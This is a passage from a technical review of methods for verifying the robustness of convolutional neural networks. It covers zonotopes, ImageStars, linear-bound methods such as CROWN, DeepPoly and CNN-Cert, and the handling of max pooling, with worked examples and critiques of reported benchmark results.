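Max pooling is also piecewise linear, so a hybrid zonotope can represent the output of each window exactly. But Zhang and Xu combine the windows' output sets in every possible way, which is exact only if the windows vary independently. Suppose one window outputs max(4 + a, 5) and another outputs max(4 − a, 5). Each can reach 6, so the combined set contains the pair (6, 6), which would require a to be both 2 and −2. The result is a valid over-approximation, but it does not support their claim that the method can compute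 the exact set for networks with max pooling. Keeping a as a shared variable, as they do for ReLU, would solve the problem.

Two settings, ρ and γ, let the user trade accuracy for speed. The verifier uses ρ to decide which neurons have so little effect on the next layer that it can remove them. It multiplies the width of each neuron's range by the sum of the absolute values of its outgoing weights, and removes the neuron if the result is at most ρ. Suppose a neuron's output lies in [0, 0.1] and its outgoing weights are 0.5 and −0.3. The result is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the verifier would remove the neuron if ρ = 0.1. To keep the set an over-approximation, it adds the interval [0, 0.05] to the bias of the next-layer neuron that had the weight 0.5, and [−0.03, 0] to the bias of the one that had the weight −0.3.

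The second setting, γ, controls which unstable ReLUs keep their binary variable. For a ReLU whose input lies in [l, u], the verifier divides the smaller of |l| and u by the larger. If the ratio is above γ, the verifier keeps both pieces. Otherwise it replaces them with the triangle around them, which needs no binary variable. In the running example, the input lies in [−1, 3], so the ratio is 1/3. The verifier would keep both pieces with γ = 0.2 and use the triangle with γ = 0.5. When ρ and γ are both zero, neither step approximates anything.

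The verifier also needs a range for every neuron, which Zhang and Xu get from CROWN, a fast bounding method. The output set is still exact, because the ReLU encoding works with any range that contains the true one. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) also uses CROWN to get these ranges, since exact ones would take two mixed-integer programs per neuron, but its networks have no convolution. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses hybrid zonotopes during training, and it also covers only fully connected networks.

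Zhang and Xu tested two convolutional networks on 1,000 MNIST images. Every pixel above a brightness threshold could take any value from 0 to a small limit, on a scale of 255. They compared their method with α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that tightens its bounds but does not search through cases. The table gives the share of images each method proved robust, with hybrid zonotopes first and α-CROWN second.

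| Threshold | Limit | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 245 | 2.55 | 86.2%, 86.2% | 86.5%, 86.5% |
| 230 | 3.8 | 80.9%, 80.9% | 80.5%, 80.4% |
| 200 | 12.75 | 69.2%, 67.9% | 68.8%, 66.7% |

Verification with hybrid zonotopes took between 0.5 and 3.6 seconds per image on average, about 2 to 5.5 times as long as with α-CROWN. It proved more images robust than α-CROWN did mainly at the largest perturbation, where the difference was 1.3 percentage points on the small network and 2.1 on the large one. The paper does not give the values of ρ and γ, so it is unclear how close the computed sets were to the exact ones. It also does not compare the method with a complete verifier, which could have shown how many of the remaining images were robust.

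The other test used a CIFAR-10 network with four convolution layers, two fully connected layers and no pooling, and let every pixel vary by up to 0.001 or 0.01. Removing neurons reduced the network from 62,464 to 3,295 at the smaller perturbation and 3,812 at the larger one. Zhang and Xu describe this as a 90% reduction in each layer, but at the larger perturbation the last layer shrank only from 512 neurons to 269. Reducing the network and computing the reachable set took 3.19 seconds on average. The paper does not report how many images the method proved robust, so this test shows that the set is quick to compute but not whether it is tight enough to prove robustness.

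## Enclosing the outputs in one larger set

In the worst case, the ReLU layer after the example convolution splits one exact set into 2²¹⁶³² pieces. To keep a single set, a verifier can replace the pieces at each layer with one simpler set that contains them all. Because of this over-approximation, the verifier sometimes has to return "unknown".

The time saved can be large. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, tested both approaches on the 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks. The property was that the system never advises "clear of conflict" when a slower aircraft is ahead. Their exact method took 470 seconds to prove the property for 42 networks and find violations in the other three. Their approximate method took 19 seconds and proved it for 32. It returned "unknown" for the other 13, ten of which do have the property.

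### AI2: cutting a zonotope and joining the parts

Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) report in *AI2* that they were the first to apply this idea to convolutional networks. They took it from abstract interpretation, a theory of program analysis that replaces all the values a program could compute with a simpler set that contains them. Their analyser, AI2, can use boxes, zonotopes or general polytopes. Boxes lose every relation between neurons, and analysis with polytopes took several days even on the smallest networks, so most of the useful results came from zonotopes.

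In the running example, the zonotope for the patch is a centre plus one direction scaled by a number e₁ in [−1, 1], with a = 2e₁. AI2 writes a convolution as a matrix with repeated weights and applies that matrix to the centre and the directions. This step is exact and gives 1 + 2e₁ here.

At an unstable ReLU, AI2 cuts the zonotope in two, sets the neuron to zero in the negative part, and rejoins the parts. In the example, the cut restricts e₁ to [−0.5, 1] in one part, where f = 1 + a, and to [−1, −0.5] in the other, where f = 0. Plotted against a, the two parts form a bent line. No zonotope has this shape, because every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so AI2 has to find one that contains both parts. The cut can also add impossible points when there is more than one direction, because a slice of a zonotope is usually not a zonotope.

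AI2 handles max pooling the same way, with one case for each value in the window. It first reorders the values so that each window's values are adjacent. For each value in a 2 by 2 window, it then keeps the part of the zonotope where that value is the largest and deletes the other three values. It joins the four resulting parts before moving on to the next window.

Joining zonotopes immediately loses the most precision, so AI2 can also keep several, up to a limit the user chooses. When the number exceeds this limit, AI2 joins the two zonotopes whose bounding boxes have the closest centres. The running time then grows only polynomially with the limit, whereas an exact method has no limit on the number of pieces.

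Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on two convolutional networks modelled on LeNet, one for MNIST digits and one, with about 53,000 neurons, for CIFAR-10 photographs. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, they let every pixel above 1 − δ take any value between its original value and 1. They used ten images from each data set and six values of δ from 0.001 to 0.085. Each run finished within a minute and a half on the MNIST network and within an hour on the CIFAR-10 network.

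On the MNIST network, zonotopes proved robustness for 80% of the images at δ = 0.025 and at δ = 0.045, while boxes proved it for none at δ = 0.025 or above. The difference was smaller on CIFAR-10, where both proved the same properties at the two largest values of δ. Each setting used only ten images, so each image changes the result by ten percentage points.

Reluplex did not support convolutional networks at the time, so the comparison with AI2 used fully connected ones. On an MNIST network with 1,200 neurons and a limit of one hour per property, AI2 with up to 64 zonotopes proved 57 of 60 properties and Reluplex proved three. Without the limit, Reluplex often needed more than a day for properties that AI2 had proved. On networks of up to 600 neurons, the two proved roughly the same properties. However, Reluplex returned counterexamples for some properties of the largest network, which AI2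 cannot do.

Gehr and colleagues also used AI2 to measure how well training methods defend a network. For 20 images, they found how far they could move each image in the direction of a known attack and still prove robustness. The average distance was 0.026 for an ordinary MNIST network and 0.209 for one trained on a multi-step version of the attack. Two defences based on single-step attacks reached only 0.031 and 0.042. These figures are lower limits, so they partly depend on how easy each network is to analyse.

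### DeepZ: one formula for every unstable ReLU

Joining zonotopes is slow and imprecise because the general procedure ignores the shape of the ReLU function. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), Singh, Gehr and colleagues replaced the join procedure with a formula in their verifier, DeepZ.

Suppose a ReLU's input b can take any value from l to u, with l negative and u positive. The formula encloses the bent graph of f = max(0, b) between two parallel lines of slope λ, where λ is between 0 and 1. The lower line is λb, which touches the graph at b = 0. The graph is furthest above this line at one of its ends, by −λl at b = l or by (1 − λ)u at b = u. The strip between the lines must be at least as tall as the larger of these two distances. The first distance grows with λ and the second shrinks, so the strip is thinnest when they are equal:

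−λl = (1 − λ)u, which gives λ = u/(u − l).

The height of the strip is then −ul/(u − l). Half of it, μ = −ul/(2(u − l)), goes into the centre of the zonotope, and the other half becomes the size of a new direction with its own number e:

f = λb + μ + μe, with e in [−1, 1].

In the running example, l = −1 and u = 3, so λ = 0.75 and μ = 0.375. The enclosure is

f = 0.75(1 + a) + 0.375 + 0.375e,

with a range of [−0.75, 3]. The true range is [0, 3], so the zonotope contains negative values that no ReLU can produce. A horizontal strip, with λ = 0, would have given the correct range. But it would also have lost the connection between f and a, and its area would have been 12 instead of 3.

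The connection matters as soon as a later layer combines f with something else that depends on a. Take f − a, which in fact lies between 1 and 2. A verifier that only knows the two ranges gets [−2, 5]. The zonotope gives

f − a = 1.125 − 0.25a + 0.375e,

which lies in [0.25, 2]. Smallest area is still only a rule of thumb, because the best slope depends on the property. To prove that f is never negative, for example, the horizontal strip works and the optimal one fails.

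The formula changes only one neuron's expression. The time to apply it grows linearly with the number of directions. Each unstable ReLU adds a direction, so larger perturbations, which make more ReLUs unstable, take longer. Unlike Reluplex, DeepZ accounts for rounding by storing every coefficient as a small interval and rounding the ends outwards.

Singh and colleagues found that DeepZ was faster and considerably more precise than AI2 on a small fully connected network. On a convolutional MNIST network with 88,500 hidden neurons, DeepZ proved robustness for 97% of the images when every pixel could vary by 0.1, taking 133 seconds on average.

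| Largest change per pixel | Proved robust | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |

Both networks were trained with DiffAI, which uses the same kind of enclosure to make networks easier to verify. The results show that zonotopes can handle networks of this size, but not that they would do as well on networks with ordinary training.

### ImageStars with extra variables

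A zonotope is an ImageStar whose only constraint is that each weight lies between −1 and 1. General ImageStars allow other linear constraints on the weights, so they can fit a ReLU more closely than a strip can. Tran and colleagues use this closer fit in the approximate version of their ImageStar method, which never splits a set.

At an unstable ReLU, the verifier introduces a new variable t for the output. In the running example, t has three constraints:

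t ≥ 0

t ≥ 1 + a

t ≤ 0.75(a + 2)

The first two hold because max(0, 1 + a) is at least as large as both 0 and 1 + a. The third is the straight line between the ends of the graph, from t = 0 at a = −2 to t = 3 at a = 2. The graph bends upwards, so it never rises above this line. Together the constraints form a triangle, which is the same relaxation that the mixed-integer encoding gives when its 0/1 variable can take fractional values. Its range is [0, 3], which is exact, and its area is 1.5, half that of DeepZ's strip. (The ratio is the same for any l and u.)

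To store the result, the verifier sets the neuron's entry to zero in the anchor image and in all the old generators. It then adds a new generator, weighted by t, that has a 1 in that entry and zeros everywhere else. The old weight a stays in the set, and the constraints connect it to t.

Max pooling also gets one new variable for each window with more than one candidate. For max(4 + a, 5), the constraints are

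m ≥ 5

m ≥ 4 + a

m ≤ 6

where 6 is the largest value that any pixel in the window can take. The range [5, 6] is exact again, but the upper limit does not depend on a. At a = −2 the true maximum is 5, while the constraints allow anything up to 6. The inequality that Ostrovsky and colleagues use in Cnn-Abs would give m ≤ 5.5 + 0.25a, which is exact at both ends. Part of the precision lost at pooling layers is therefore avoidable without any splitting.

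The property from the Cnn-Abs example shows what the triangle gains over the strip. There, the verifier has to prove that y stays positive, where

y = m − f + g − 2.5,

and g = ReLU(d), with d between −1 and 1. To treat m as a zonotope, one can write it as 5 + ReLU(a − 1) and use DeepZ's formula.

| Enclosure | Lowest possible y | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A separate interval for each neuron | −0.5 | unknown |
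| Zonotope | −0.75 | unknown |
| ImageStar with new variables | 0.25 | proved |
| Exact set | 0.5 | proved |

The ImageStar proves the property with a single set, whereas the exact method would have to split the set. The zonotope does worse than plain intervals here because it allows f to exceed its true maximum for a given a and g to be negative.

For a ReLU layer with N values, the method adds at most N variables and 3N constraints. The layer with 21,632 ReLUs would need at most 21,632 new variables and 64,896 constraints. A pooling layer with 5,408 windows of 2 by 2 values would add at most 5,408 variables and 27,040 constraints, since each window has four lower limits and one upper limit.

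These numbers are tiny compared with 2²¹⁶³² sets, but each new variable adds a generator as large as the layer's whole output. Tran and colleagues therefore warn that the approximate method may use a lot of memory even when it saves time. The ranges also take longer to compute. A verifier can find a neuron's range in a zonotope by adding up absolute values, but with an ImageStar it has to solve linear programs that grow with each layer.

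### Relaxing several ReLUs together

A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The triangle is the tightest convex set that contains the graph of one ReLU, so a method that treats ReLUs one at a time and keeps its sets convex cannot improve on it. *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) improved on it by treating several ReLUs together.

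Their example contains the two neurons x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ discussed earlier, with x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1]. Write t₁ and t₂ for their values after the ReLU. Intervals alone limit t₁ + t₂ to 4, although the sum never exceeds 2. The triangles give

t₁ ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1

t₂ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1

and therefore t₁ + t₂ ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. This is better than 4 but still too high. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both neurons have the value 1, and each triangle allows its output to be 1.5. It does so because each triangle has to allow for inputs up to 2, although the two neurons can never both be near 2.

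If the verifier looks at both neurons together, it can use the fact that their sum is 2x₁ and never exceeds 2. Singh and colleagues derive the additional constraint

2t₁ + 2t₂ − (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) ≤ 2,

or t₁ + t₂ ≤ 1 + x₁. The largest possible sum is now 2, which is exact.

The k-ReLU method relaxes groups of k ReLUs in the same layer jointly. It first bounds sums and differences of the neurons' inputs to capture how the inputs depend on each other. It then cuts the resulting region into up to 2ᵏ parts, one for each combination of active and inactive states, and applies the ReLUs exactly in each part. It uses the smallest convex set that contains all the parts as the relaxation for the group. Because the computation grows exponentially with k, the method computes this set directly only for groups of two or three. For larger groups, it combines the constraints from smaller subsets.

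On a fully connected network with nine layers of 200 neurons, the box around the possible outputs had a volume of 4.5 × 10¹⁴ when the verifier treated ReLUs one at a time. The volume fell to 5.1 × 10⁷ when it treated them in pairs and to 3.0 × 10⁵ in groups of three. Because the box has ten dimensions, the reduction from single ReLUs to groups of three is equivalent to making each side about eight times shorter.

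The clearest evidence that grouping ReLUs helps on a convolutional network comes from a test on 100 MNIST images, in which every pixel could vary by up to 0.12. The network had 3,604 neurons and ordinary training. The verifier proved robustness for 20 images when it handled ReLUs singly and for 35 when it handled them in groups. How it chose the groups hardly mattered, since it proved 34 with random ones.

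The gain was much smaller on networks trained to resist attacks. Singh and colleagues proved a residual network with 107,496 neurons robust on 245 of 290 images, compared with 243 for DeepPoly, the method they were refining. DeepPoly took 12 seconds per image on average, and the refined method took 91. Joint relaxations seem most useful where a network has many unstable neurons that depend on each other.

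### The ImageStar tests on MNIST

Tran and colleagues compared their approximate ImageStar method with a zonotope method based on DeepZ and the polytope method mentioned earlier, based on DeepPoly. They trained three convolutional networks on MNIST, with accuracies of 98%, 99.7% and 99.9%, and chose 100 images that the networks classified correctly.

The attack darkens the brightest pixels. In the mildest setting, it affects about 15 pixels per image, and each can take any value between 0 and 0.5% of its original brightness. In the hardest, it affects about 25 pixels, and the limit is 1.5%. The attacked pixels are therefore always almost black, and each varies by less than four grey levels out of 255. The original image is not in the perturbation set. A proof here means that the network still recognises the digit whichever of these nearly black values the pixels take.

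The table gives the number of images proved robust out of 100 and the total time, first for the polytope method and then for ImageStars.

| Network | Setting | Proved robust | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | mildest | 86, 87 | 11 s, 16 s |
| Small | hardest | 65, 71 | 54 s, 119 s |
| Medium | mildest | 86, 99 | 214 s, 52 s |
| Medium | hardest | 38, 88 | 3,148 s, 2,462 s |
| Large | mildest | 90, 99 | 917 s, 67 s |
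| Large | hardest | out of memory, 99 | –, 1,523 s |

The ImageStar method proved more images robust than the polytope method in every setting. It was slower on the small network but faster on the other two. On the large network, the polytope method ran out of memory in four of the nine settings, on a computer with 63 gigabytes. In the other five, the ImageStar method was on average 16.65 times as fast.

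The zonotope method did not prove any image robust on any of the networks. For one image of a 0 on the small network, it took 93 seconds, and its output ranges were far too wide to prove robustness. The polytope method proved the same image robust in 0.3 seconds, and the ImageStar method did so in 0.74 seconds.

However, Tran and colleagues re-implemented both rival methods in their own tool, NNV, for these tests instead of running the original tools, and a re-implementation can be much slower or less precise than the original. They attribute the zonotope method's slowness to the many new variables it introduces. But the ImageStar method also introduces a new variable for each unstable ReLU, so this can explain the difference only if the zonotopes' wide ranges made many more neurons appear unstable.

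The polytope method's memory failures may also be specific to NNV, which stores the polytopes as star sets, the vector form of ImageStars. Müller and colleagues later ran a version of DeepPoly on nearly a million neurons with 16 gigabytes of memory.

The paper's appendix has a fairer test, against the original DeepZ tool. It uses a CIFAR-10 network that came with DeepZ and has four convolution layers and two max pooling layers. The comparison covers the 48 of 100 test images that the network classified correctly. As in the AI2 tests, the brightest pixels could become brighter.

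| δ | Proved robust: DeepZ, ImageStar | Time: DeepZ, ImageStar |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 48, 48 | 115 s, 78 s |
| 0.008 | 46, 47 | 122 s, 155 s |
| 0.01 | 46, 47 | 123 s, 154 s |
| 0.012 | 44, 46 | 130 s, 454 s |
| 0.015 | 44, 46 | 129 s, 468 s |

The original DeepZ came within two images of the ImageStar method in every setting, and at the largest perturbation it was more than three times as fast. Its running time hardly changed with δ because it solves no linear programs. The two experiments use different networks and perturbations, so the appendix does not prove that the re-implementation caused the poor result on MNIST. It does show that zonotopes can work on convolutional networks, which the MNIST result alone might lead readers to doubt. ImageStars give tighter enclosures, but how much this matters depends on the network and on how well the rival method is implemented.

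The NNV versions of the competing methods also performed poorly on the aircraft networks. For the property in which another aircraft is ahead and slower, approximate star sets proved 32 networks safe, while the zonotope method proved one safe and the polytope method proved none.

### NNV since 2020

NNV is a free MATLAB toolbox developed mainly at Vanderbilt University. Its users can choose between exact and approximate methods for the same network. When an approximate method cannot prove a property, NNV can run the network on random inputs and report a violation if it finds one.

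*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the third version of the tool, which came out that year. Version 2.0 had added support for recurrent networks and networks that label every pixel of an image, along with "relaxed" star methods that improve scalability. The third version adds VolumeStars for videos and three-dimensional medical scans, GraphStars for networks that work on graphs such as power grids, and ModelStars for uncertain weights. All three are built like an ImageStar. In a VolumeStar, the anchor and the generators are whole videos or scans, and the verifier passes them through three-dimensional convolutions in the same way.

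*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that NNV finished fifth of 13 tools and α,β-CROWN came first. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown", and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The final score adds up the results from all the benchmarks, equally weighted, so a tool also benefits from supporting many kinds of network. NNV's rank is therefore weak evidence of how tight its enclosures are on convolutional networks.

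The third version of NNV also has a probabilistic mode for networks that are too large for its other methods. It runs the network on sampled inputs and uses conformal inference, a statistical technique, to construct a set that contains the output with a stated probability. The analysis time depends on how long the network takes to run, not on its architecture. Tumlin and colleagues use this mode on large networks that segment lung X-rays, where exact analysis is impossible. The guarantee is weaker than robustness, because a counterexample may still exist if it is rare enough among the sampled inputs.

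## Bounding the outputs with linear functions

An ImageStar gains a generator for every unstable ReLU. If all 21,632 ReLUs in the example layer were unstable, the new generators, stored in full, would contain 21,632 × 21,632 entries, or about 468 million. A verifier that stores no set needs only four numbers per ReLU, the slope and intercept of one line above the ReLU's graph and of another below it. It then combines the lines from all the layers into two linear functions of the pixels, one never below the output and one never above it. Plain intervals take even less memory and computation, but they don't record how each neuron depends on the pixels.

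The two best-known methods of this kind are DeepPoly and CROWN. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018) introduced CROWN, which also works for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. For ReLU networks, the two methods are nearly the same.

### Two lines for each ReLU

A stable ReLU needs no approximation. For an unstable one, whose input b lies between l and u, the upper line is the top edge of the triangle from the previous section:

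f ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l)

In the running example, where b = 1 + a lies in [−1, 3], this gives f ≤ 0.75a + 1.5.

The lower bound f ≥ λb is valid for any slope λ between 0 and 1. The triangle relaxation uses both extremes, f ≥ 0 and f ≥ b, but a method that allows only one lower line must use a single value of λ.

| λ | Lower line | Least value of f | Area between the lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
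| 0.75 | 0.75(1 + a) | −0.75 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 + a | −1 | 2 |

Fast-Lin, an earlier method, always makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, which gives the same strip as DeepZ. CROWN and DeepPoly choose the slope that leaves the smaller area: 1 if u is larger than −l and 0 if u is smaller. In the running example they use f ≥ 1 + a, which allows outputs as low as −1, although a ReLU never goes below 0. The smallest area therefore gives the worst lower limit here. The rule is still a reasonable default because, as with DeepZ, the connection between f and a usually matters more than the minimum of f. Zhang and colleagues report that choosing the lines separately for each neuron let them prove robustness for perturbations up to 26% larger than with Fast-Lin.

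### The backward pass

To bound an output, the verifier starts from the last layer and replaces each neuron with one of its lines, layer by layer, until only pixels remain. It chooses the line based on the sign of the neuron's coefficient. For a lower bound, it uses the lower line if the coefficient is positive and the upper line if it is negative. In DeepPoly, this procedure is called back-substitution.

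The property from the Cnn-Abs example shows the procedure. The verifier has to prove that y = m − f + g − 2.5 stays positive, where m = max(4 + a, 5), f = ReLU(1 + a) and g = ReLU(d), with a in [−2, 2] and d in [−1, 1]. Writing m as 5 + h, with h = ReLU(a − 1), gives

y = h − f + g + 2.5.

The input of h lies in [−3, 1], so its lower line is h ≥ 0. For g, the two slopes leave equal areas, and the verifier can take g ≥ 0. The coefficient of f is negative, so f gets its upper line. The result is

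y ≥ 0 − (0.75a + 1.5) + 0 + 2.5 = 1 − 0.75a,

which falls to −0.5 at a = 2. The verifier has to return "unknown", although the true minimum is 0.5.

The last step, finding the least value of a linear function over the perturbation set, does not require a linear program. If every pixel can change by up to ε, the worst case moves each pixel by ε in whichever direction lowers the function. For a function A·x + c and an original image x₀, the minimum is therefore

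A·x₀ + c − ε(|A₁| + … + |Aₙ|).

Similar formulas exist for other ways of measuring a perturbation. For instance, if ε limits the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, the largest |Aᵢ| replaces the sum in brackets.

The verifier also needs l and u for every ReLU before it can draw any lines. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) explains that DeepPoly stores these two numbers for each neuron, along with two linear expressions in earlier neurons. The verifier computes l and u by running the same backward pass from every neuron, starting with the first layer, rather than from the output alone. Müller and colleagues identify these passes as the main bottleneck. They also point out that each pass reads data only from earlier layers, so a graphics processor can handle all the neurons in a layer at the same time.

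### CNN-Cert keeps the bounds convolutional

CROWN was designed for fully connected layers. Boopathy and colleagues extended it to convolutional networks with CNN-Cert, which computes the bounds without expanding filters into matrices.

Suppose a filter with the weights (1, −1) combines two neighbouring ReLUs, f₁ and f₂, whose inputs b₁ and b₂ lie in [−1, 3] and [−3, 1]. For an upper bound, f₁ gets its upper line, 0.75b₁ + 0.75, and f₂ gets its lower line, 0. This gives

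f₁ − f₂ ≤ 0.75b₁ + 0.75.

If an earlier filter with weights (1, 2) produced b₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ and b₂ = x₂ + 2x₃, the bound becomes 0.75x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.75. This is again a filter, with weights (0.75, 1.5, 0) over a window of three pixels. The same happens in two dimensions, where the bound after four layers of 3 by 3 filters has at most 81 coefficients per input channel, compared with 784 for a whole MNIST image.

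However, the new filter does not share weights across positions. One position to the right, the weight 1 applies to f₂, whose upper line has slope 0.25, so the filter there is different. CNN-Cert has to store a separate filter for every position, so its advantage shrinks as the windows grow.

CNN-Cert handles batch normalisation and skip connections exactly. Batch normalisation only scales and shifts the bounds. A residual block adds its original input to the output of the layers that input skipped, so CNN-Cert adds 1 to that input's coefficient in the combined filter.

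To find the largest perturbation it can prove safe, CNN-Cert tries a perturbation size ε and checks whether the lower bound on the correct class's score exceeds the upper bound on a rival's. If so, it tries a larger ε, and otherwise a smaller one. Bounding the two scores separately, as the paper describes, can lose precision. Suppose the scores are 2 + a and 1 + a, where a ranges from −2 to 2. The first is always higher by 1, but its lower bound is 0 and the upper bound on the second is 3, so the check fails. A verifier can avoid this by bounding the difference between the scores directly, treating it as one more affine layer.

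### The reported speed-ups

The abstract of the CNN-Cert paper claims speed-ups of up to 17 times over Fast-Lin, 11 times over CROWN and 366 times over a dual LP method, which solves linear programs instead of using fixed lines. Each figure comes from a different MNIST network. The last column gives the average perturbation for which each method could prove robustness, first for CNN-Cert and then for the other method.

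| Rival | Network | Time: CNN-Cert, rival | Proved perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-Lin | 3 layers, 6,260 neurons | 0.26 s, 4.43 s | 0.506, 0.437 |
| CROWN | 8 layers, 14,560 neurons | 18.3 s, 208 s | 0.0237, 0.0237 |
| Dual LP | 4 layers, 8,680 neurons | 2.33 s, 853 s | 0.0491, 0.0456 |

The first row measures a perturbation by the sum of the changes to all pixels, and the other two by the largest change to any pixel. Most of the averages in the paper come from ten images.

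CNN-Cert and CROWN prove robustness to the same perturbation because they use the same lines, so CNN-Cert's only gain over CROWN on ReLU networks is speed. Its 8% lead over the dual LP method is more surprising. If both methods started from the same neuron ranges, a linear program over the triangles could not give a looser bound than any single choice of lines. The lead must therefore come from CNN-Cert's tighter ranges for the intermediate neurons.

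The sparse version of Fast-Lin that Boopathy and colleagues wrote was slower than CNN-Cert on the networks discussed earlier, but faster on some larger ones. On an eight-layer network with 58,240 neurons, it took about 60% as long as CNN-Cert, which took 422 seconds per image. The growing windows could explain this speedup. However, CNN-Cert proved that network robust to a larger perturbation, 0.0147 compared with 0.0112.

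The accuracy of these bounds is known only for very small networks. On a fully connected network with two layers of 20 neurons each, Reluplex computed that the smallest change that could cause an error was 0.083 on average, while CNN-Cert proved robustness to changes of up to 0.037. CNN-Cert's bound was less than half the exact value even on this small network.

On larger networks, the only available comparisons are attacks and statistical estimates. For a seven-layer network that classifies small photographs from the Tiny ImageNet collection, CNN-Cert proved robustness to changes of up to 0.0003 and took an hour and a half per image. A statistical estimate, which carries no guarantee, put the smallest harmful change at 0.0056, and attacks needed a change of 0.48. The true value could be anywhere between 0.0003 and 0.48, which makes the certificate hard to interpret.

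The verifier handles batch normalisation exactly, but it proved less robustness for a network that used it. On a four-layer MNIST network, the proved perturbation was 0.0492 without batch normalisation and 0.0105 with it. Attacks also succeeded with smaller changes when the network used batch normalisation (0.079 instead of 0.149), so part of the drop probably reflects a less robust network. But the proved value fell by a factor of nearly five and the attack value by a factor of less than two, which suggests that the bounds also became looser.

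### Better lines for smooth activation functions

DeepCert is built on CNN-Cert and improves it by bounding the sigmoid and similar functions with tighter lines. Wu and Zhang presented it in 2021 in *Tightening Robustness Verification of Convolutional Neural Networks with Fine-Grained Linear Approximation*.

For a sigmoid whose input lies in [−4, 1], the upper line connects the two ends of the graph. CNN-Cert draws the lower line through the right end of the graph so that it touches the curve further left. At −4 this line is at about −0.45, while the sigmoid is 0.02. DeepCert uses the tangent parallel to the upper line, which is at −0.17 there. Wu and Zhang call their DeepCert approximation the tightest in such cases, but the two lower lines cross, and at the right end CNN-Cert's line matches the sigmoid's value of 0.73 while DeepCert's gives 0.54. DeepCert's pair of lines does enclose a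 smaller area.

DeepCert proved robustness for perturbations up to 76.6% larger than CNN-Cert did, and up to 286.3% larger than CROWN did. These gains do not extend to ReLU networks, where the same rule gives Fast-Lin's parallel lines. With those lines, the lowest output in the running example would be −0.75. DeepCert also uses CNN-Cert's bounds for pooling layers unchanged.

### Lines for max pooling

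For max pooling, CNN-Cert bounds the maximum of a window with one linear function above it and one below. It uses the same family of upper bounds as Cnn-Abs, in which a free parameter determines a constant and the coefficients of the window's values. CNN-Cert sets the parameter so that the coefficients add up to 1, if possible. The lower bound is then the same weighted sum without the constant, which is valid because a weighted average cannot exceed the maximum.

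For p in [0, 4] and q in [1, 3], the ranges in the Cnn-Abs example, both coefficients are 0.5. The bounds are

0.5p + 0.5q ≤ max(p, q) ≤ 0.5p + 0.5q + 1.5.

DeepPoly has a simpler rule. Its lower bound is the value with the largest lower limit, here q, and its upper bound is the largest upper limit of any value, here 4. The table compares the two rules at the corners of the region.

| p | q | True maximum | DeepPoly | CNN-Cert |
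|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 4 | 0.5 to 2 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 to 4 | 1.5 to 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 to 4 | 2.5 to 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 to 4 | 3.5 to 5 |

Neither rule is better everywhere. CNN-Cert's upper bound varies with p and q, which helps when a later layer subtracts a term that depends on them, but it exceeds 4 when both are large.

A third option is to turn the maximum into a chain of ReLUs. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *CAPM*, start at y₀ = 0 and compare one value at a time:

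yⱼ = yⱼ₋₁ + ReLU(vⱼ − yⱼ₋₁)

Starting at zero is safe because the values in these networks come from ReLUs and cannot be negative. CAPM gets the range of vⱼ − yⱼ₋₁ by subtracting the ranges of the two terms, because a full backward pass for every comparison would take a lot of computation. It then solves the dual of the relaxed problem. In linear programming, every permitted solution of the dual gives a valid lower bound on the original problem, even if it is not the best one. CAPM can therefore choose its slopes by a fixed rule and compute the bound in one backward pass, without an optimiser.

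Bai and colleagues added pooling layers to standard test networks and compared CAPM with DeepZ, DeepPoly and PRIMA, a slower method that relaxes several neurons jointly. These are the results for three MNIST networks with ordinary training.

| Network, perturbation | Proved robust: CAPM, DeepZ, DeepPoly, PRIMA | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Small, 0.03 | 65%, 0%, 40%, 79% | 1.1, 3.8, 9.5, 230 |
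| Medium, 0.01 | 93%, 89%, 95%, 96% | 4.7, 5.9, 11, 15 |
| Large, 0.01 | 73%, 0%, 86%, 86% | 338, 120, 1,493, 5,560 |

CAPM is much faster than PRIMA but proves fewer MNIST images robust. On the large network it also proves fewer than DeepPoly, so the paper's claim that only CAPM achieves "effective verified robustness in a reasonable runtime" on such networks seems too strong for MNIST. The evidence for CAPM is better on CIFAR-10 photographs. With a perturbation of 0.0024, it proved 87.5% of the images robust on the small network, compared with 26% for PRIMA, 25% for DeepPoly and 1% for DeepZ.

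The comparison leaves out CNN-Cert. Bai and colleagues write that no verification results existed for networks with max pooling, but CNN-Cert reported some in 2018. The omission matters because the two methods are closely related. For p and q above, a ReLU chain with parallel lines gives the same two bounds as CNN-Cert, as it does for any window with two values if CNN-Cert can make its coefficients add up to 1. Larger windows can give different results. The experiments show that CAPM's bounds for pooling are better than DeepPoly's on some networks, but they don't show whether they are better than CNN-Cert's.

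### Optimising the slopes

All these methods fix their lines by a rule, although a different slope may suit the property being verified better. α,β-CROWN instead treats the slopes as variables, which the α in its name stands for. Bai and colleagues attribute the method to Wang and colleagues (2021) and call it the state of the art.

In the example with y, the verifier used h ≥ 0. If it uses h ≥ λ(a − 1) instead, the bound becomes

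y ≥ 1 − λ + (λ − 0.75)a,

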